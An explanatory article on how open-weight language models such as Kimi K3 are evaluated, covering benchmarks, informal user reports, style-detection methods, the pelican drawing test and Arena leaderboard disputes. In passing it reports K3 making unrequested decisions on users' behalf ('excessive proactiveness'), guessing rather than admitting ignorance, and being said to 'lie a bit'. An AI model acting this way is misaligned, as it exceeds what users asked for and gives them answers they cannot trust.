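# Public evaluation of open language models: which reported behaviours get tested and which do not

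## Open models and the claims made about how they behave

A large language model is a computer program that writes text using numbers called parameters or weights. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that during training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of these numbers until the program can predict, and eventually generate, humanlike text. After training, the weights hold much of what the model has learned.

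An open-weight model is a language model whose trained weights anyone can download and run, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Many people in the field reserve "open source" for models that come with their training data and code too. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), describes that level of openness as uncommon. The weights matter most for studying how a model behaves, because a tester can run the model and observe what it does without knowing what it was trained on. Without the training data, however, the tester cannot check whether the model saw the test questions during training.

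Users of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, send text to the company's computers and get text back. The company controls what happens in between and can change it without notice. The programmer Simon Willison gives a small example in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (2026). He tried the Chinese model Kimi K3 through its maker's service before the weights were released, and noticed that the single word "hi" counted as 86 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). He suspected that a hidden instruction of about 85 tokens preceded every message, but the model would not reveal it. Someone who has the weights can write the instruction or leave it out, use the same copy of the model throughout a test, and give the whole set-up to a sceptic.

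In principle, anyone can test an open-weight model. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a later model in the same series as Kimi K3, gives the few lines of commands needed to do so on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In practice, most people lack the hardware to run the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) reports that its files take up 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running it on 64 or more specialised chips. Most people who test a model that size rent access from someone who has the machines.

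### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 (17 July in China). It made the model available through its apps and API, and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Within a day, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) had ranked K3 third on its composite index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On 19 July Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions, as Caixin reported in *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026), because requests in the first 48 hours had brought its computers close to their limit. Moonshot released the weights on Hugging Face on 27 July.

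For eleven days, the public could use K3 only through Moonshot's service, and many people who tried could not get an answer. Much of what people came to believe about the model dates from those days.

### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. AutomationBench, a benchmark from the software company Zapier, tests how well models carry out workflows in business software. K3 scored 53% on the version that Artificial Analysis runs.

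A composite index is a weighted average of several benchmarks, reported as one number. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index drew on nine evaluations when K3 scored 57 on it in July. That score is a position on a scale, not a share of tasks solved, and Artificial Analysis changes the evaluations behind the scale from version to version. Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 55 in October, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It was two points below K3, although its score on the AutomationBench version had by then risen to 73.3%.

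First-party evaluation is testing by a model's own developer, and third-party evaluation is testing by anyone else. On the launch page for its model Ergo, Amazon (2026) marks scores from independently run leaderboards with a dagger and leaves its own unmarked. Two testers can build different tests from the same benchmark, and the developer's score is not always the higher one. Moonshot's own run of K3 on the 600 public AutomationBench tasks gave 30.8, which was lower than the third-party score.

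When there is no answer key, testers often use a model judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. Moonshot used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge for a benchmark called MCP Atlas.

A host is a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines and sells access to it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that he expected Databricks to become a host for K3. Quantization means storing a model's parameters at lower numerical precision to save memory and cost. Moonshot trained K3 to work with weights in a four-bit format, so its 2.8 trillion parameters fit into 1.56 terabytes. The common 16-bit format would need about 5.6 terabytes. The test configuration includes the host, the precision, the reasoning setting (how long the model works on a problem before it answers), any filters, and the sampling settings (how much chance enters the choice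 of each word). For its published scores, Moonshot ran K3 at maximum reasoning effort and set the temperature, the main sampling setting, to 1.0.

### Two kinds of claim

Anyone who doubts a claim such as "K3 scores 53% on these workflows" can run the benchmark again under the same configuration, because the tasks and scoring rule already exist. Claims such as "it flatters less", "it writes better" or "it refuses oddly" are about qualitative behaviour, which is how a model acts, including its tone, flattery, honesty and refusals, as distinct from how many set problems it solves. Such a claim is a reported behaviour when a user, a journalist or a developer makes it without a systematic test.

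Reports about how a model behaves are usually too vague to be true or false until someone specifies how to test them. For example, a person might post that one model flatters less than another after some conversations with both. To test that claim, an evaluator must first choose the situations, such as a user showing the model a weak business plan or a poem, or insisting on a wrong date. The evaluator must also define flattery. A model that praises every plan and then lists its faults will pass under one definition and fail under another, and agreeing with a user who happens to be right isn't flattery. If the situations or the definition change, two models may swap places even though neither model has changed.

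An early user's essay, *Kimi K2 personal review part 1*, describes Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as no less sycophantic than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and puts Kimi K2 "in a different league". The essay draws on the user's own experience with the models and also cites a public leaderboard, Spiral-Bench, where K2 ranked fifth overall. A year later, Kimi K3 scored close to Claude on a small sycophancy test named after the phrase "You're absolutely right!". These two findings neither support nor contradict each other, because they concern different models, situations and standards. A reader learns rather little from them about whether Kimi models flatter less than others.

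Claims about how well a model writes are also hard to test when they don't say what kind of writing they mean. *On Kimi K3* (thezvi), by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, includes reactions from several users. One called K3 a "pretty okay writer", another found it great for everything including writing, and a third placed it much further from the best models on writing than on code. None of them named a kind of writing, so they may all be right. *Kimi K3 broke 90%!* (art, 2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, reported that K3 had passed 90% on ErrataBench, which measures how well a model finds and fixes errors in long texts. The post recommended K3 as the best choice for "writing and editing in the English language" for people running models on their own hardware. The benchmark result supports the claim about editing, at least for proofreading, but it doesn't measure how well K3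 writes prose of its own.

A qualitative behaviour can be measured if someone fixes the situations and the standard. Artificial Analysis did this for a kind of honesty in one of its tests of K3. It asked factual questions and recorded how often the model, when it could not answer correctly, guessed instead of admitting ignorance. K3 answered 46% of the questions correctly, up from 33% for the previous model, Kimi K2.6, but its rate of guessing also rose, from 39% to 51%. Nobody could have inferred the increase in guessing from the composite index, which rose by 13 points.

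Measurements of flattery, tone and refusals were rare at launch. Moonshot's launch post has a table of 35 benchmark rows covering code, office work, reasoning and vision, but none covers these behaviours.

### What circulated before the weights

Moonshot itself made one of the most specific claims about K3's behaviour. Under its benchmark table, the company warned of "excessive proactiveness", meaning that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when a request is ambiguous or a small problem comes up. Developers have little reason to invent faults in their own products, so the warning deserves some credence, but Moonshot did not say how often this happens or give examples. The writer Philipp Dubach ran K3 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, around 19 July. In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* (2026), he found K3 more likely than Anthropic's Claude Opus to make "an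 energetic decision I did not ask for". He describes his front-end trial as a single run with no control, and he cites Moonshot's warning himself, so his account only weakly corroborates it.

Dubach also found K3 very slow at first, although Artificial Analysis measured it at about 62 tokens a second, against 57 for Claude Opus 4.8. He wondered whether the cause was time spent reasoning, the routing service he used, or his own habits. The reasoning setting is a plausible cause, because K3 ran only at maximum effort at launch. When Willison asked it to draw a pelican on a bicycle, it used 13,241 tokens on reasoning and 3,417 on the answer. Other users complained that K3 thought too long about easy problems. Their complaint was at least as much about the setting as about the model, and Moonshot later added lower effort settings.

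One user posted that K3 "thinks it's Claude 1 in 10 times". This should be the easiest of the circulating behavioural claims to check, because everyone would agree on what counts as a hit. The result could still depend on the question's wording, its language, and whether Moonshot's suspected hidden instruction preceded it. Another user, who had waited through several retries for a first reply, wrote that the model "seems to lie a bit". Others found it a delight to talk to, or reported that it had no guardrails for cybersecurity work. Latent Space's *Kimi K3 2.8T-A50B* (2026), a roundup of first-day posts, includes a post by a user who thought K3 trailed Claude on taste.

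Some of these people may well have been right, but few had used the model for long. Mowshowitz wrote that access was spotty and that he was more uncertain about K3 than he usually was about a new release. Journalists had even less evidence. On launch day, Axios reported in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that K3 "may rival" the best American systems, and warned that developers could not yet inspect or run it themselves. A second Axios article the same week, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, dropped the "may" and said K3 rivalled them "in key benchmarks", although outsiders still had no weights to run.

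### Who releases open-weight models now

Many developers besides Moonshot release open models. The table lists the main ones as of December 2026, with a recent model or model family for each where one stands out. It leaves out many smaller developers. A year earlier, Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations alone, including Baidu, Huawei and ByteDance.

| Country | Developer | Open-weight models |
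|---|---|---|
| China | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| China | Z.ai | GLM 5.3 |
| China | DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| China | Alibaba | Qwen family |
| China | Tencent, Xiaomi, MiniMax | one model each among the five most used on the marketplace OpenRouter in July 2026 |
| United States | Amazon | Ergo |
| United States | Thinking Machines | Inkling, Inkling 2 Small |
| United States | Meta | Muse Spark Open; earlier the Llama family |
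| United States | Nvidia | Nemotron family |
| United States | OpenAI, Google | open-weight families beside their stronger closed models |
| France | Mistral | Mistral Large 4 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model on 3 December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a scale that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. K3.1 Pro scored 337, Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, scored 323, and Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model, scored 368. These scores put K3.1 Pro about three months behind the closed models and Ergo about six.

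People produce capability scores quickly. K3.1 Pro was ranked on the composite index on 23 October, the day Moonshot opened it to users and twelve days before the weights were released. People could start commenting on its manners, honesty and prose the same day, without choosing situations to test or agreeing on a standard. What happens to a claim about behaviour between the first post and an independent test?

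## What users' informal reports can show

Most claims about a new model start with someone trying a few of their own prompts and judging the answers by their own standards. People who do this informal testing usually call it vibe-testing. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed users about the practice, collected public examples, and ran an experiment to test whether different prompts or standards change which model wins.

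### How people test models for themselves

Itzhak and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers through posts on sites such as X and Reddit. Nearly all had a technical background, and 92% used AI tools every day. Of those who answered the question, 82% said they had vibe-tested a model. This high share is unsurprising, because people with no interest in the subject had little reason to volunteer, and the survey defined vibe-testing broadly enough to include unintentionally noticing a model's tone.

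Asked about their methods, about 74% of respondents said they tried tasks from their own work, 65% compared models side by side, and 39% ran the same prompt again to see whether the answer held up. Half improvised their prompts, and only 10% kept a consistent set, so many informal reports probably rest on prompts that users will never run again.

Of the respondents, 86% said a model had at some point felt significantly better or worse than its scores suggested. Even so, when they rated how closely their impressions matched published results on a scale from 1 to 7, half chose 5 or 6 and nobody chose 1. The qualities they most often thought benchmarks missed were how well a model fit their way of working (61%), its style or personality (41%) and how it handled vague requests (34%).

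For examples of the practice, the researchers gathered 40 public comparisons: 20 YouTube videos, 10 Reddit threads and 10 blog posts or news articles. They searched for model names with words such as "vs", "feels" and "vibes", and kept a source if it named a model, described at least one actual prompt or task, and judged the result qualitatively. Two language models then picked out the tests and proposed categories, which the researchers corrected and merged with their own.

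The resulting list has seven ways in which users vary what they ask and eleven in which they vary how they judge. The first seven are the kind of task, its difficulty, its real-world setting, the role or audience the user specifies, how much the user leaves vague, how strict the constraints are, and whether the user supplies material to work from. The other eleven are how the user compares answers, correctness, clarity, mental effort, tone, fit with the user's work, friction (how hard the model is to steer), handling of ambiguity, consistency across attempts, trustworthiness, and how human the model seems.

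The collection can't show how common any of these habits are, because the researchers searched for subjective language and chose sources for variety. It also has little on open models. Only two of the 40 titles name one (Llama 3 in one, DeepSeek and Qwen 2.5 in the other). The list works better as a checklist for reading other people's reports. The "pretty okay writer" verdict on Kimi K3, for instance, covers only the judging side.

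### The same models under different tests

Itzhak and colleagues took 100 short Python exercises from each of two coding benchmarks, MBPP+ and HumanEval+. They wrote profiles of four imaginary users: a beginner, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. GPT-5.1 rewrote each exercise as each user might put it. As a control, the researchers made neutral rewrites, which changed the wording without adding anything about the user.

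Four pairs of models answered the prompts. Model judges then compared the two answers from the point of view of the user described in the profile, on qualities such as clarity, tone and fit with the user's work. Each judge saw every pair of answers twice, with the order swapped. If only one answer passed the benchmark's automatic tests, it won. Otherwise, the winner depended on the judges' verdicts, weighted by the priorities in the profile.

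The table gives the share of MBPP+ exercises that the first model in each pair won. GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma-3 4B and both Qwen3 models are open-weight.

| Pair | Prompts | Beginner | Intermediate | Researcher | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 against GPT-OSS-20B | original | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| | personalised | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o | original | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
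| | personalised | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro against Gemma-3 4B | original | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| | personalised | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-32B against Qwen3-14B | original | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| | personalised | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

On the original prompts, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's much smaller open model, on 3% of exercises when the imagined reader was a beginner and on 91% of the same exercises when the reader was an advanced developer. The researchers looked at the answers and found that GPT-5.1 tended to give a short solution, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote at length, like a tutor.

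When the beginner's prompt asked for explanations, GPT-5.1's share rose from 0.03 to 0.77. With the neutral rewrites it was 0.06, and they changed no result in the table by more than 0.08. So a student who pastes in a bare exercise may honestly report that the open model teaches far better, while one who describes what they need may report the opposite.

This may hold less well for real students, because the personalised prompts were elaborate and few beginners write like that. One original exercise is a one-sentence request for a function that checks whether two numbers differ in one bit. The beginner's version is more than 150 words long and includes requests for notebook-ready code, paragraphs beginning with "Explanation:" and small experiments to try afterwards. When the researchers added only one to three words, such as "simple", GPT-5.1's share for the beginner rose only to 0.16.

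The size of the effect also depended on which models did the rewriting and judging. With Qwen3-32B writing the prompts and GPT-5.1 no longer among the judges, the beginner's figure rose from 0.04 to 0.40. Self-preference by the judges doesn't explain the original result, because the figure still rose from 0.07 to 0.72 when the researchers counted only judges that were not contestants. A profile based on a real beginner's Reddit posts gave a similar rise, from 0.04 to 0.68, on 25 exercises.

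The human check is the weakest part of the study. The model judges agreed with one another on 78% of comparisons. Six graduate students then judged a small sample, limited to shorter answers on which at least two model judges agreed. The students matched the model judges 89% of the time on original prompts but only 50% of the time on personalised prompts, where they agreed with one another just 40% of the time, which is no better than chance. Itzhak and colleagues call the results on personalised prompts inconclusive because there were only eight such items and the students found the long answers exhausting to compare.

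The evidence is therefore stronger for the effect of readers' standards than for the effect of their prompts. It also all comes from single-turn coding, where automatic tests can at least show whether an answer works. Nobody has such a test for flattery or prose style, and users could well disagree more about those.

### VibeCheck and the measurement of style

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) had earlier automated both finding and measuring differences in style, such as one model being friendlier than another.

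The method starts with a set of prompts and two models' answers to each. GPT-4o reads them in batches of five and proposes traits on which the answers differ, describing the low and high end of each (formal to friendly, for instance). Two cheaper models then judge new pairs of answers. For each trait, a pair scores 1 if model A's answer is higher, −1 if it is lower, and 0 if the two are equal or the trait doesn't apply. If a judge's verdict changes when the order of the answers is swapped, it counts as a tie.

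Dunlap and colleagues' three criteria for a useful trait are that different judges agree about it, that it separates the two models, and that it helps predict which answer people prefer. They measure separation by averaging the scores over all prompts. If model A is friendlier than model B on 60 prompts out of 100, less friendly on 20 and equally friendly on 20, the score is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4. The method drops traits on which the judges barely agree or the models barely differ. It then looks for new traits in the pairs of answers that the remaining traits don't distinguish, usually for three rounds.

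The researchers ran VibeCheck on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. Meta's open model Llama-3-70b was about as popular there as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although it did worse on traditional benchmarks. VibeCheck found that Llama used more humour, more bold and italic type and more examples, and commented less on ethics. Using the ten best traits, a simple statistical model could match the answers to the models 80% of the time.

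So people who believe they can recognise a model by its manner may well be right. But the traits predicted which answer a voter preferred only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and a ready-made list of ten common traits did about as well. Preferences also varied by task. Humour and emotional language were associated with winning votes on writing prompts and losing them on technical ones.

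Other tests gave higher figures. On maths problems that both GPT-4o and Llama-3-405B had solved correctly, the traits predicted which model wrote an answer 97% of the time and which answer was preferred 73% of the time. Llama tended to over-explain. For image captions by GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the figures were 99% and 89%. However, the preferences in these tests came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they show what model judges like. GPT-4o was judging its own maths answers, which won 76% of the comparisons, and Dunlap and colleagues warn that model judges can favour their own output.

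In an earlier study, 200 people had compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones and listed the differences. VibeCheck recovered most of their list, but it missed that ChatGPT kept to the literal question where people digressed, and that it sometimes made up facts. The second is the one most users would want to know about. The VibeCheck researchers suspect that the GPT model proposing the traits had the same weakness and so failed to detect it. Running VibeCheck again can also produce different traits, so it is better for generating claims than for settling them.

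Later work has taken the idea in two directions. Itzhak and colleagues describe *Vibe Checker* (2025), by Zhong and colleagues, which adds instructions to coding tasks and uses a program to check whether they were followed. This removes the unreliable model judge but leaves out softer qualities. In their own experiment, Itzhak and colleagues keep the model judge and study what suits one kind of user, whereas VibeCheck looks for differences across a whole population.

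### One prompt for two years

Simon Willison has given almost every notable model the same request since October 2024: "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". SVG is an image format that describes a drawing in text, so a model that outputs only text can produce one. Willison explained in *Pelicans on a bicycle* (2024) that he chose the subject because he liked pelicans and doubted that any such drawing was in the training data. He began with 16 models. By late November 2026 he had tagged 163 posts with the test's name.

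The test began as a joke about how absurdly hard it is to compare models, but for a year or so the better models tended to draw better pelicans. This stopped holding in April 2026, when Willison (2026) found that a compressed 21-gigabyte version of Alibaba's open Qwen3.6, running on his laptop, drew a better pelican than Claude Opus 4.7. It also drew a better flamingo riding a unicycle, a prompt he had kept secret. He very much doubted that Qwen was the more useful model.

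A fixed prompt is still good for showing changes within one model or model family. At its default reasoning level, DeepSeek V4 Flash drew a mangled bicycle with a disconnected frame (Willison, 2026). At the high setting, it drew a sound one. Z.ai's GLM models had their own style up to version 5.2, but from 5.3 their pelicans looked much more like those of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Willison (2026) has also used the drawings to guess which company was behind an unnamed preview model. Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting used 128,000 tokens on the request and returned no picture, an odd failure that an average score could easily hide.

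A single drawing is weak evidence of a model's usual quality, however. In November 2025, Willison sent the prompt to Kimi K2 Thinking twice, once directly to Moonshot and once through the marketplace OpenRouter. Moonshot was the only company hosting the model, so both requests should have reached it. One drawing showed a duck or goose on an ordinary bicycle, and the other showed a white bird in a propeller hat standing on something like a penny-farthing. More pelican drawings would not test whether a model can use tools reliably through a long conversation, which Willison now thinks matters most.

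Readers often ask whether companies train their models on the prompt for a pelican riding a bicycle. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025), Willison replied that he would catch them by trying other animals on other vehicles. Willison (2025) later pointed to Tom Gally, who had run 30 prompts of the same form on nine models. Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, was the first to test the suspicion properly, and had seven models, including the open GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, draw every combination of eight animals and six vehicles three times.

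A model judge rated the 1,008 drawings from 1 to 5. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. Some combinations are harder to draw than others, so Castillo also checked whether any company's models did better on the pelican on a bicycle than their drawings of other pelicans and bicycles would predict. GLM-5.2 had the largest advantage, 0.35 points, which was well within what chance could produce.

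The result is evidence against blatant training on the prompt, but the margins of error averaged about 0.6 points either way, and Castillo's experiment would not have detected a company that trained on SVG drawings in general. The experiment cost about $80. Willison praised it, called his own benchmark "deeply unscientific" and described his earlier checks as random.

### Why posts cannot show how common a behaviour is

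Willison publishes the pelican drawings he gets from models whether they are good or bad. Most users post only when something strikes them as notable, which can make a rare behaviour look common.

Suppose that 1,000 people try a new model and 20 of them (2%) get replies that name another company as its developer. Half of those 20 post about it, which gives 10 posts. Of the other 980 users, 1% post something about the model, which gives about 10 more. About half of all the posts then describe the behaviour, although 98% of users never saw it.

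These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. To estimate the true rate from the posts, a reader needs to know how much more likely people are to post if they have seen the behaviour. In the example, they are 50 times as likely. If they were only five times as likely, the same even split of posts would mean that about 17% of users had seen it, and if they were equally likely, 50%. The ratio probably also varies between behaviours, since a model that gets its own name wrong makes a better post than one that is slightly too wordy. Counting complaints therefore doesn't even show which fault is most common. Roundups and news stories then select again from what people posted.

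The share of users who see a behaviour can also differ greatly from the share of answers that show it. If a model does something odd in 2% of its answers, independently each time, someone who sends it 100 messages has an 87% chance of seeing the oddity at least once, so most heavy users could truthfully report it. Light users may miss even a fairly common behaviour. If Kimi K3 did claim to be Claude one time in ten, as one user posted, a sceptic who asked three times would have a 73% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

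### What informal reports are good for

Benchmarks measure only what their designers thought to test, so users' reports can reveal behaviours that nobody would have anticipated. For example, in an update to his notes on the July 2025 release of xAI's Grok 4, Willison reported that the model sometimes searched for Elon Musk's posts on X when asked about controversial topics. When he asked the open model GLM-5.1 to draw a pelican, it returned a whole web page that he had not requested.

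Some of these surprises would not show up in a score. The programmer Theo Browne asked GPT-6.2 Astra to make a new level for a video game. Two hours in, according to Willison, it stopped to ask Browne which of two obscurely named files one of its own internal processes wrote to. A person waiting for the program would notice the interruption, but a benchmark that grades only the finished program would not record it. Similarly, human readers had already noticed the made-up facts that VibeCheck missed.

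A single report can show that a model is capable of a behaviour, provided it includes the complete transcript and the settings. It can't show how often the behaviour occurs or whether another model does it less. A claim that needs a comparison, such as one user's view that Kimi K2 keeps its writing quality when it reasons, remains open until someone makes that comparison.

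## Leaderboards ranked by public votes

Some websites rank models using comparisons made by thousands of people. The best known is Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one or declares a tie. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) report in *Leaderboard Hacking* that Arena's text leaderboard is based on more than 5 million votes.

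Ranking models by public votes avoids two weaknesses of informal reports. Voters don't see which company's model wrote each answer, and a dull comparison counts as much as a striking one. But each voter still chooses the prompt and the standard for judging the answers, and a vote doesn't record the voter's reason.

### From votes to ratings

A simple win rate would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each language model one rating and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the gap between two ratings. On Arena's scale, which follows the Elo ratings used in chess, the chance that model A beats model B is:

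1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

On 16 July 2026, Kimi K3 had 1,679 points on Arena's leaderboard for web-page code and Claude Fable 5 had 1,631. With this 48-point lead, K3 should win about 57% of their contests in which voters pick a winner.

Arena's software finds the ratings that make the collected votes most probable. This lets it rank models that voters have never compared directly. If model A is rated 100 points above B, and B 100 points above C, then A should beat B 64% of the time and C 76% of the time. The prediction can fail if A is better at code and C is better at poetry, because a single rating can't represent both strengths. An overall rating therefore depends on what voters ask.

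Each rating also has a margin of error. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家, listed Claude Fable 5 first on the text leaderboard in early September with 1,507 points, plus or minus 5, from 27,189 votes. The top ten models were within 15 points of each other, so the leader should beat the tenth model only about 52% of the time. Kimi K3 was twelfth with 1,489. Arena publishes a range of possible ranks for each model, based on which margins of error overlap, but news stories usually report a single rank.

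### Private tests and unequal data

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. They combined about 2 million comparisons, most of them public, with the leaderboard's history, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and they began the study because they thought Arena was showing one of those models too rarely.

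To find models that companies were testing in secret, the researchers collected 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta before its Llama 4 release, and 10 to Google. Including the separate image leaderboard, Meta's total was 43. Models sometimes name the wrong maker, so the researchers counted only consistent answers and called the method approximate. Users had already noticed some of this testing. A comment in the newsletter thezvi cited a Reddit thread and included a guess that Meta had tested seven or more variants.

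Testing on Arena also gives a developer data. A company that serves its own model sees every prompt Arena sends it. A developer whose model runs on someone else's machines could request only 20% of the data involving that model, which put many open-weight developers at a disadvantage. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. A separate group of 41 models with published training data or code received 8.9%.

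The researchers found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. About 88% of open-weight models had dropped out, either officially or in this way, which is modestly higher than the 80% of closed ones. Removals can also distort the ratings of the models that remain. The share of Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that left early kept a rating based on a different mix of prompts. In a simulation with four imaginary models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking. The simulation does not measure how much removals affected the ranking of any real model.

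To estimate how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples coming from Arena. They compared each with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% at 30% and 49.9% at 70%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 64.4% and 65.9% respectively. The extra data improved the model's performance on Arena-style prompts but not its general knowledge.

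### The gain from publishing only the best variant

A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the highest scorer will tend to publish one whose score is too high by chance. If 27 variants are equally good and each measured rating has a random error, the highest rating will be about two standard errors too high on average. With a standard error of 10 points, that is about 20 points, which implies a win rate of 53% against an equally good model.

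| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess of the best, in standard errors | In points, if the standard error is 10 | Apparent win rate against an equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 51% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 52% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 53% |

A new model's rating could realistically be off by 10 points. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of an open-weight Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, and got ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, each with a margin of error of roughly 20 points. Four other models ranked between the copies.

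The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and follow the same normal distribution, and that the published rating uses only votes from the test period. If the variants differ in quality, part of the top-scoring variant's lead is real. Later votes also reduce the excess due to luck. When only a tenth of a model's votes come from the test period, about a tenth of the excess remains, or 2 points in the example.

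Twenty more points would have moved Kimi K3 from twelfth place to first on the text leaderboard of September 2026, although a twenty-point advantage is small in any one comparison.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Its launch announcement, which Willison reproduced, advertised a leaderboard score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second, but Meta released a different one for download.

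In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena (now Arena) said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a custom model optimised for human preference. LMArena published more than 2,000 contests for people to inspect and said it was adding the downloadable model to the leaderboard.

The news site The Decoder reported that the experimental version fell from second to fifth under "style control", a setting that tries to discount the effect of length and formatting on votes. Presentation therefore explains some of its success, though apparently not most. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

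More votes wouldn't have solved this problem. They would have made the experimental version's score more precise without testing the model that users were downloading.

### What survives the operators' reply

In a point-by-point reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena did not dispute the count of 27 variants. It argued that any developer could test as many as the system had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. The researchers had found no private variants from academic laboratories. Arena also said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, but it promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants, which suggests the earlier policy had not made this plain.

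Arena has the better case on the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues give it as about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Both figures come from simulations, and Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrived. This is consistent with the calculation above if the standard error is about 5 points. Arena also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, but a developer allowed to choose between them would still have published the higher score.

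In an independent MIT study, *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that submitting extra copies of a competitive model helps its developer when there are enough models and votes, even if voters behave as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. In simulations based on Arena's ratings from January 2026, some models rose seven or more places with one extra copy. These copies were all public, which is a different tactic from private testing. For private testing, the researchers agree with Arena that the gain from luck disappears if the public rating uses only new votes.

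The dispute over data shares is mostly about definitions. Arena complained that the researchers had credited open models with only 8.8% of the data, and said the true figure was 40.9%. The published paper gives open-weight and fully open models a combined 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree. Arena defended showing the best models more often by saying that it improves users' experience. That may be a good reason, but it still gives the companies with the best models more data.

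Arena's objection to the training experiment is also fair. ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with a model judge, so the doubled win rate doesn't show that a model's rating from human votes would rise by a similar amount. But the result does suggest that training on the data probably helps. Also, 7.3% of Arena's prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month.

Both sides have commercial interests. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

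### The rules in 2026 and Kimi K3's first place

Since 18 September 2025, Arena has labelled models it tested anonymously before release "preliminary" until they collect enough fresh votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require a developer that wants a score published before its model's public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Arena removes the model if they differ. It also keeps a public list of retired models.

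These changes deal with the Maverick problem and much of the lucky-variant problem. Arena has not met Singh and colleagues' main request, which was to publish every score and cap the number of private variants. Developers can still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't like. An April 2026 version of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also let a developer choose the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's message. Someone who downloaded the weights and ran them without that instruction might have seen different behaviour.

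Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from ordinary one-model chats that it turns into comparisons partway through. Arena found that these votes were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the one used earlier in the chat. It now corrects for both biases.

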